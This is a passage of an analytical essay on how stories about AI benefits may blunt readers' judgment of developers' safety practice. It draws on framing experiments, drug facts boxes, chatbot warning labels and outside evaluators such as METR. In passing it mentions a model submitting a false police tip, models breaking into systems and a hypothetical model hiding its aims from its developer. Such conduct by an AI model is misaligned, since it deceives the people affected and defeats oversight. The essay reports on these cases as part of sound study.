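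They therefore also compared stories by what the published press releases contained. When a press release had an explicit caveat about cause and effect, 20% of the stories included one, compared with almost none when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that reporters seldom add such a caveat themselves and omit it about four times in five when the press release has one. Cautious claims did not measurably reduce coverage, so developers have little reason to fear that admitting a weakness will get them less publicity.

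All these press releases came from universities, journals and research funders, which gain less from a favourable story than a company does. AI developers are more like drug companies in this respect. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research* (Kuriya, Schneid and Bell, 2008) examined 235 press releases from large drug companies reporting research and found that 21% did not make the source of the data clear.

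### How the press covered Anthropic's prospectus

News stories about Anthropic's prospectus led with the dangers, even though the filing included a founders' letter about curing major diseases and described AI's benefits in its introduction. This suggests that benefit stories don't simply make reporters less alert to risk. Nolan called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, and Mills described them in much the same way. CBS News opened by writing that Anthropic had presented its technology as a game-changer for humanity, then added, "A dangerous game." ABC News reversed the filing's order, quoting several warnings before the introductory passage on benefits.

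So the benefit narrative did not set the tone, but reporters may already have been looking for the dangers. Six weeks before the filing, Semafor published *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a spoof list of risk factors for AI companies that included the collapse of civilisation. Mentions of extinction are also unusual in a prospectus, which makes them newsworthy.

A news story can lead with danger without examining safety practice. ABC News reported that Anthropic has safeguards against misuse but concedes that they are incomplete and that people have got around them. Nolan relayed Anthropic's doubts about measuring how its models behave. Both points concern safety practice, but they came from the filing, and a careless developer could have made them too. To tell a careful developer from a careless one, a reader would need to know how often the safeguards fail, who checked and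 how rivals compare.

Some of the coverage drew on evidence from outside the company. In a photo caption, ABC News cited a statement by Philadelphia police that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. Mills also recounted the break-ins by four of the company's models, though that account came from the filing.

Time pressure may be part of the explanation. Mills and Nolan published on the day the filing became public, and reading all of it would have taken nearly seventeen hours. Finding a warning about extinction is easier on a deadline than checking whether a safeguard works.

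### What the critics found

Two longer critiques, published two and four days after the filing, focused more on how Anthropic runs itself. Both argued that the filing, despite its length, left out or played down something important.

Chakravorti, who objects that the filing covers harm to shareholders but not to everyone else, compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. The register includes people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, and Kenyan workers who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement", which would say who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Those are questions about safety practice. However, he is judging the filing against his own register, and these two examples involve other organisations'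 systems, so their absence from Anthropic's prospectus is not surprising.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing as closely as he reads system cards, thinks it plays down the danger. He objects that the company mentions existential risk only in the passive voice and treats making AI follow human intentions as a mostly routine problem. ABC News quotes a passage that begins "Concerns have been raised", which leaves it unclear whether the company shares them. Nolan reports that Amodei himself has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

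The filing can be highly unusual for a prospectus and still be milder than what Anthropic's chief executive says elsewhere. Reporters who compared it with other prospectuses found it alarming, while Mowshowitz compared it with his own view of the danger.

Mowshowitz also examined Anthropic's governance and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He noted that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A reader who took the trust as a sign of careful testing would learn from this that it isn't one.

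### Why a few articles can't settle it

These articles all concern one filing, and stories about the same document tend to resemble one another. When Schwartz and colleagues planned their study, they assumed a correlation of 0.5 between stories about the same research. On that assumption, n stories about one document carry as much information as this many stories about different documents:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.5)

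The four news stories on the prospectus therefore provide as much information as 1.6 independent stories, and a hundred would provide as much as just under 2. To learn how journalists respond to benefit stories, researchers need to study coverage of more documents.

They would also need a comparison, because nobody knows how reporters would have covered the same prospectus without the founders' letter, or with the same letter and much weaker safety practice. A prospectus is also unusual because the law requires it to list risks. Reporters covering a product launch may start from a post that hardly mentions any.

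A better study would follow Schwartz and colleagues' method. Researchers could collect a hundred or more AI releases, record whether each launch post included benefits, harms and test results, and check which of these appeared in news coverage. If news stories about careful and careless developers differed less when the launch post had a long benefit narrative, that would suggest the narrative weakened journalists' scrutiny.

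### How officials read evidence

Regulators often have training that most reporters lack, but presentation can still affect their judgment. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2018), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), whose job includes turning evidence into policy advice.

In one question about a disease expected to infect 12,000 people, officials chose between a treatment with a certain result and a gamble with a one-in-three chance that everyone would live. Some read that the certain treatment would save 4,000 people, and others read that 8,000 people would die. When the question was about saving lives, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% when it was about deaths. Similarly, an official might react differently to "193 safe answers in 200" than to "7 dangerous answers in 200".

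Another question tested whether officials could read a small table of results. In one version, 223 of 298 patients who used a skin cream for a rash got better, as did 107 of 128 who didn't. More users than non-users recovered, but at a lower rate (75% against 84%), so the data suggest the cream makes rashes worse. Other officials saw the same numbers, labeled to show whether poor people's incomes rose or fell after local governments raised the minimum wage. In each version, the researchers swapped the labels for half the participants, which reversed the right answer.

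Officials answered correctly 65% of the time for the skin cream, but only 45% for the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing. Their answers can also be arranged to show how sensitive they were to the data:

| Subject | Chose the bad outcome when the data showed it | Chose the bad outcome when the data showed the good one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Minimum wage | 48% | 59% | −11 points |

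The skin cream data moved officials toward the correct answer, but the minimum wage data moved them slightly away from it, apparently because more of them took a shortcut that the table was designed to make fail. Officials' answers also varied with their politics. Those who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 points less likely than neutral colleagues to answer correctly when the data showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor. Those who most favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly when the data showed that it helped.

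The minimum wage question described a more complicated study, so some of the errors may have come from difficulty rather than politics. Still, an official who strongly believes that AI will cure diseases, or that it will end in disaster, might misread a developer's test results in the same way. The experiment doesn't show that a benefit story creates such beliefs.

Elected politicians are no less susceptible to framing than ordinary citizens. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave similar questions to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. According to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41% of the politicians chose the gamble when the disease question was about lives saved and 80% when it was about deaths. Among ordinary citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%.

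The prospect of public attention didn't reliably help on a different question. Politicians decided whether to put another $100 million into a disappointing loan programme, and 84% voted to do so, compared with 71% of citizens. Those who imagined that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking voted about the same way as the others. (The department running the programme had predicted that the money would come back, so voting yes was a mistake only for someone who should have doubted the department's forecast.)

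### How toxicologists judge chemicals

Toxicologists more closely resemble the people who would assess Tarn's chemical tests. In *Evaluating chemical risks*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1997) surveyed 312 members of the British Toxicology Society, who disagreed considerably about how toxic a chemical was even when they had all read the same summaries of animal studies. They generally thought chemical risks were quite low. They doubted that animal studies could predict effects in people, yet were fairly confident that scientists could assess risks to human health.

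In Canada, *Intuitive Toxicology II* linked toxicologists' technical judgments to their employer, gender and worldview. People who already think chemicals are safe may be more willing to work for a company that makes them, so the link with employer doesn't show that employers change their scientists' minds.

In a 2002 essay on the affect heuristic, Paul Slovic and his colleagues described later work in which British toxicologists, like the public, tended to rate beneficial things as less risky. The toxicologists also gave quick ratings of how good or bad various chemicals seemed, then judged the risk of an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. All those risks should have been about equally low, but the toxicologists thought the chemicals they disliked were more dangerous. Expertise evidently doesn't remove the affect heuristic. If AI evaluators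 are similar, knowing that Tarn 2 may help patients could make its answers about toxic gas seem less serious to them too.

### From biased people to institutions

These experiments tested individuals answering survey questions, usually alone, whereas regulators decide as organisations, with rules, colleagues and lawyers. Dercon (2016), then DFID's chief economist, made this distinction in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, warning that his own results do not mean the organisations are biased.

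Talking to a colleague helps with some mistakes. In a follow-up by Banuri and colleagues, 81 DFID economists answered the questions alone in the morning, and most answered them again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the data question rose by 12%, though practice could explain some of that. Discussion did not reduce the effect of framing. Banuri and colleagues suspect that discussion works best when there is a right answer that everyone can recognise once somebody points it out. If they are right, talking to a colleague would help a reader notice a missing retest more than it would help them judge whether the remaining risk is worth accepting.

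A regulator is better protected than a newspaper reader if it can demand the data, such as all 200 of Tarn's answers and the results with the filter on. Fixed criteria also help. If the rule allows at most 2 bad answers in 200, a model with 7 fails, however much the official likes the drug story. A regulator that can take weeks to decide also needn't rely on the quick impressions that seem to strengthen the affect heuristic. An agency that lacks legal power, staff or a clear standard loses much of this advantage.

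None of this helps much if the regulator depends on the company's account. Suppose three officials each have a 40% chance of overlooking the missing retest. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. But if they all work from a company summary that mentions the filter and omits the retest, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance could stay close to 40%. Banuri and colleagues add that officials can defeat their own safeguards, such as by choosing sympathetic reviewers or hiding doubtful assumptions in footnotes.

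A duty to promote the industry may also weaken scrutiny. The United States split up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s after critics argued that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. Many British regulators must now consider economic growth, although government guidance says that growth should not come at the expense of necessary protections. Such a duty gives benefit stories a legitimate place in decisions, but it doesn't show that officials who hear them become worse at judging tests.

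### Benefits in official decisions about AI

Medical device regulation offers a fairly clear case of officials considering benefits. In 2018, the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Under the approval route it used, the agency had to weigh the device's probable benefits against its probable risks. It had data from a study of 900 patients, in which the system correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. The same data measured both the benefit and the main risk, a missed diagnosis, so a better story about preventing blindness could not have made up for a poor result.

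California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was less precise about benefits when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation that serves the public good. He agreed that the state needed safety rules, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. He put no figure on the benefits the bill might have prevented, so it is impossible to tell how much they influenced his decision.

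## Which ways of presenting benefits and risks help readers judge safety practice?

A useful remedy for dulled scrutiny widens the gap between readers' ratings of strong and weak safety practice. A warning that only made readers more suspicious might take 10 points off everyone's rating of Tarn. That would cancel a level shift, but readers would be no better at noticing the missing retest. Hardly anyone has tested whether remedies widen the gap, and apparently nobody has tested remedies on an AI developer's documents, so most of the evidence comes from medicine and investing.

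### The drug facts box

In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) describe a one-page table they designed because advertisements and labels often leave out how well a drug works. The table gives the percentage of patients who had each outcome with and without the drug, using data from the FDA's reviews of clinical trials. The box for Abilify as an extra treatment for depression shows that an additional 11% of patients had a clinically important improvement and an additional 21% developed severe restlessness. A print advertisement for the drug gave no figure for the benefit and listed the restlessness with headaches, dizziness and nausea.

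Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested the box in two randomised trials, published in 2009. In one, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with real data but invented names. One drug clearly worked better. The advertisements came with facts boxes for 109 people and with the standard list of risks and side effects for the other 122. Of the people with the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those without.

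The boxes also improved people's understanding. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* reports that 70% of people with boxes recognised that one heartburn drug was much more effective, compared with 8% of people without them. HealthDay News adds that 80% realised the two drugs had similar side effects, compared with 38%. In the second trial, which covered drugs that prevent heart disease, 72% of people with boxes correctly described how much a drug reduced the risk, compared with 9% of people without them. Most people without boxes thought one of the drugs was at least ten times as beneficial as it was.

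Choosing the better of two drugs tests sensitivity, because simply becoming more hopeful or more worried about both drugs wouldn't help people choose better. But the control group never saw figures for the benefits, so the trials can't show how much the table itself helped beyond supplying this key information.

In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 people in Britain the same facts about a treatment, either in a table or in ordinary text. People who saw the table answered 79.6% of the questions about the facts correctly, compared with 69.7% for those who read the text. Six weeks later, the table group remembered only slightly more (29.8% against 27.7%). The format made no reliable difference to how much people trusted the evidence or whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative.

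The table therefore helps, but much of the large improvement in 2009 probably came from the figures in it. If the same is true for AI, rearranging what developers already publish would help readers a little, and publishing the missing results would help them more.

Brief explanations of uncertainty can also change choices. In a later trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin told some participants why the safety of new drugs is less certain. Of those participants, 53% chose an older drug over an equally effective new one, compared with 34% of the control group. Another explanation, that drugs can improve a laboratory measurement without necessarily improving health, raised from 59% to 71% the share who chose a drug proven to reduce heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol. AI tests have a similar problem. A high score on a chemistry quiz is an indirect measure of the risk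 that somebody could actually make a dangerous gas, and few readers would know how good a measure it is.

### A facts table for a system card

An AI developer could put a table like this one near the start of its system card. The first row comes from Tarn's original note, and the other two are invented.

| Hazard | Test | Result | Safeguard | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a toxic gas | 200 attempts, filter off | 7 usable answers (limit: 2) | Filter added before release | Nobody has repeated the attempts with the filter on |
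| Help with breaking into computers | 50 practice targets, two days each | 3 break-ins (no limit set) | Identity checks for some users | A real attacker could spend months |
| Hiding its aims from its developer | Not tested | None | Staff review a sample of its work | Tarn does not know how often this happens |

The table's main advantage is that it makes gaps visible. In the note, Tarn could avoid mentioning a retest, and many readers would assume there had been one. The table has a cell for retests, so Tarn has to write that there wasn't one. This works only if someone other than the developer chooses the rows, because a developer could otherwise leave out any hazard it had never tested for.

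Some cells will often stay empty. A developer may have no good test for a hazard such as a model hiding its aims, or may have a result from before it added a safeguard but none from afterwards. It may also be unable to publish a result in full safely, because the details of a successful attack would help the next attacker.

A generic entry in the last column, such as "Testing may not capture all risks," is uninformative because it would be true of every hazard and every developer. Some of the uncertainty can be calculated. In the strong version of the note, outside testers got one bad answer in 200 attempts with the filter on. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from nearly zero to about 2.8%, while Tarn's limit is 1% (2 in 200). Even with no bad answers in 200 attempts, the upper end would be about 1.8%. The retest is therefore good evidence that the filter helps, but it doesn't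 establish that the model is within the limit, and a careful developer would say so in that column.

The table should give the number of attempts rather than a rate per hundred. About 8% of the people who left comments in Brick and colleagues' study mentioned the sample size, often because they thought "out of 100" meant the researchers had studied only 100 people. The table should also be short or set the serious hazards apart, as the red type did in the Xylopinol experiment, because listing minor side effects reduced the weight readers gave to serious ones even in a drug facts box.

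It matters who fills in the table. Schwartz and Woloshin wanted the FDA reviewers who had examined the trials to write the boxes. No agency has a comparable file on Tarn 2, so Tarn would be writing its own table. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes an experiment with 203 people suggesting that investors rely less on outside information when a company's own disclosures are easy to read. A clear table from Tarn might similarly make a reporter less likely to call an outside chemist.

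Drug regulators have been slow to act on the idea. In 2013, Schwartz and Woloshin complained that the FDA wanted another three to five years to study the evidence, although Congress and one of its advisory committees had asked it to consider the boxes. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a more recent paper that Woloshin co-wrote, still recommends the boxes.

### Telling readers that the company chose its words

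Managers have a reason to write good news clearly and bad news obscurely. In *The effect of a warning on investors' reactions to disclosure readability*, Koonce, Leitter and White (2023) gave investors more or less readable versions of company news, with or without a reminder that whoever wrote a document had a choice about how to write it. When investors read clearly written good news, the warning led them to value the company less, as the researchers had intended.

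The cautionary notice did not work as intended for bad news. Investors apparently didn't believe that managers make bad news hard to read on purpose, so the notice gave them no reason to be more suspicious of it. An earlier conference version, *The Effect of a Cautionary Notice on Investors' Reactions*, had reported that the notice also lowered valuations after less readable bad news. The published result is more reliable, but the change suggests that the finding about bad news is less certain than the rest.

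In further experiments, Koonce and colleagues found that the warning worked for good news because it mentioned how managers could communicate the information, not because it mentioned the information itself. A notice on a launch post might therefore read, "Tarn chose how to describe these results." It could make readers take the drug sentence less seriously but do little to alert them to an obscure account of the failed test. This might offset a level shift. To learn whether it also improves sensitivity, researchers would need to test the notice with both good and bad safety practice.

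A more specific caution may work better. The disclaimer studied in *Disclaiming the Future* (Asay and Hales, 2018) made investors doubt a drinks company's forecasts without lowering their valuation of the company. Asay and Hales suggest placing the warning beside the forecast it qualifies and writing it in plain English, CPA Practice Advisor reports. For example, right after the sentence about bringing treatments to patients years sooner, Tarn could state that none of its molecules has yet entered a clinical trial. Asay and Hales didn't test a warning written and placed this way.

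Such a sentence would correct the benefit story but leave readers knowing no more about the filter. A legal distinction can help with that. A 2023 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's blog on corporate law, distinguishes warnings about risk from "credibility cautions", which give readers a reason to doubt the speaker, such as an admission that the speaker gave an opinion without investigating properly. Any developer could print the risk warning "The filter may fail", but a developer that had tested its filter could not honestly print the credibility caution "We have not tested the filter". By the reasoning about likelihood ratios, readers learn much about safety practice only from the credibility caution.

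### Warning labels on AI

Labels on chatbots test warnings about AI more directly, though they concern a chatbot's answers and not its developer. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation, stating that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so, which harms relationships and well-being.

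The basic label had no detectable effect. The two fuller labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot's moral qualities and how objective they rated it. But people who saw these labels remained about as convinced that they themselves were in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends.

| Effect of the label (standard deviations) | May agree when you are wrong | Same, with harms |
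|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08, not significant | −0.09, not significant |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06, not significant | −0.01, not significant |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels may give a false sense of protection, but the estimated effects on objectivity and on feeling in the right are similar. The effect on objectivity (−0.11) was statistically significant and the effect on feeling in the right (−0.09) was not. The confidence intervals for feeling in the right reach −0.19 and −0.20, so the labels could have had a small effect that the experiment did not detect, though the results rule out a large one.

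The pattern resembles that of the drinks company's disclaimer. If a banner above Tarn's note warned that companies exaggerate their products' benefits, it could likewise make readers trust Tarn less without making them ask about the filter.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested whether a disclaimer's position matters. In this small exploratory study, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short pieces of advice on finance, medicine and AI. The disclaimer appeared at the top, at the end in ordinary or bold type, or not at all. Its position had no significant effect on how much people thought it had influenced them. They rated the influence of bold disclaimers at 3.40 out of 5 on average, but they also gave an average of 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so these ratings are a poor measure of a disclaimer's influence.

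In written comments in Todkar's study, some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest and knew its limits, and one said it made them more confident in the information. This is the same problem as readers trusting a source for its candour instead of checking its claims. However, the study didn't compare participants' trust with the accuracy of the advice, so it doesn't establish that disclaimers cause overconfidence, although its subtitle suggests they do.

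### Putting the benefits in another document

If benefit stories distort judgments of safety practice, developers could leave them out of documents about safety practice. If a system card doesn't mention cures, for example, readers can't average them with the test results and have less reason to feel warmly towards the company.

The usual objection to presenting risks alone is that nobody can weigh a risk without knowing the benefit that comes with it. Woloshin made this argument to HealthDay News about side effects, and *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recommends showing doctors and patients figures for benefits next to figures for harms. David Katz, a Yale doctor also quoted by HealthDay News, described patients who refused a drug after hearing its long list of possible side effects. Similarly, someone who read only about Tarn 2 and toxic gas might want to ban a model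 that could help thousands of patients.

That objection matters when the reader has to decide whether the model should be on the market, but not when the reader is only judging whether Tarn tested its filter. A regulator could therefore have one team judge the tests without seeing the company's case for the benefits, and a second team use that judgment to decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

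Members of the public don't divide the reading among a team, and when benefits and risks are in separate documents, most will open only the more attractive one. News stories may not cover the other, since reporters tend to follow the press release.

Leaving out benefits doesn't make a risk document clearer. The medication guide that pharmacies give patients with Abilify covers side effects but not how well the drug works. Schwartz and Woloshin found that the guide neither ranked the side effects by importance nor gave their frequency.

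A compromise is to present benefits and risks in one document, with the facts table first and forecasts about curing diseases at the end. Information about benefits that bears on a safeguard, such as how many of 300 legitimate questions from drug researchers a filter refused, could go next to that safeguard.

### Rating the practice before reading about the benefits

Readers could also protect their own judgment by making it early. A form for officials or reporters might ask them to answer these questions from the test results alone, then rate the developer's safety practice out of 100:

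- Who ran the test, and who chose it?
- Did the developer set a limit before seeing the result?
- Has anyone repeated the test with the safeguard on?
- What result would have stopped the release?

They would read about the benefits only after giving a rating. They could still change the rating, but they would have to give a reason. A reader who had given Tarn's original note 40 and wanted to raise it to 62 after reading the drug sentence would see that nothing about the tests had changed.

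The idea draws on the experiment in which a retailer's good social record stopped inflating investors' valuations once the investors had explicitly assessed that record. But those investors assessed the appealing information itself, so a closer equivalent would be to ask readers to assess Tarn's claims about drugs before they turn to its tests. Researchers could compare the two orders with each other and with a group that makes no separate assessment. There is no direct evidence yet that either order makes people more sensitive to safety practice.

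Early ratings have risks too. People may defend a hasty first rating instead of revising it, and a reader who can't recognise a poor test may give it the top rating. The method also takes effort that the public is unlikely to make. In the British trial of tables, 15% of the people who left comments wrote about their difficulty with the questions or the mathematics, and many seemed distressed or eager to explain a low score. An agency can require its staff to fill in a form, but a developer can't require that of people who visit its launch page, and can at most put the safety tests above the promised cures.

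### Audits and evaluators inside the companies

All these remedies depend on what the developer chooses to reveal. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more can't fully solve this problem, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad findings. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see private information, check the company's claims, and compare its practices with its own policies and with wider standards.

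They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit. The first corresponds to the best current practice. The second is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and it has auditors see more of the company's private information and take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. If Tarn replaced its filter in March, a favourable audit from February would no longer apply.

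Anthropic and OpenAI took a step in this direction in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should examine it privately and publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, that let it redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. OpenAI had previously arranged for outside teams to test models, including GPT-5, before release.

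METR's first reports under the new terms show what readers gain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Readers could hardly have reached that second conclusion from Anthropic's public documents, and a company has little incentive to volunteer it.

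The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It has a serious limitation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It was also allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

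Some redactions matter less. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

A right to block a whole report does more damage than a right to redact it, because readers never learn that the blocked reports exist. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 60 favourable and 40 critical, and companies block half of the critical ones. Readers then see 80 reviews, 75% of them favourable. Anthropic had such a veto over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic let the reviewers publish without redactions, and they made only minor changes after its feedback.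 That is to Anthropic's credit, but a reader who saw only the published review would be right to give it somewhat less weight than one the company could not have blocked.

Some critics doubt that METR can be a real check on Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company. As evidence of this closeness, SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold is some evidence that it will contradict the company in public, although the disagreement didn't change the overall verdict of low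 risk.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Readers who see only that a developer has evaluators in its offices may credit it with passing an inspection without having read the results. Tarn's facts table could guard against this by stating under each outside result who chose the test, how much access the testers had and what Tarn removed from their report.
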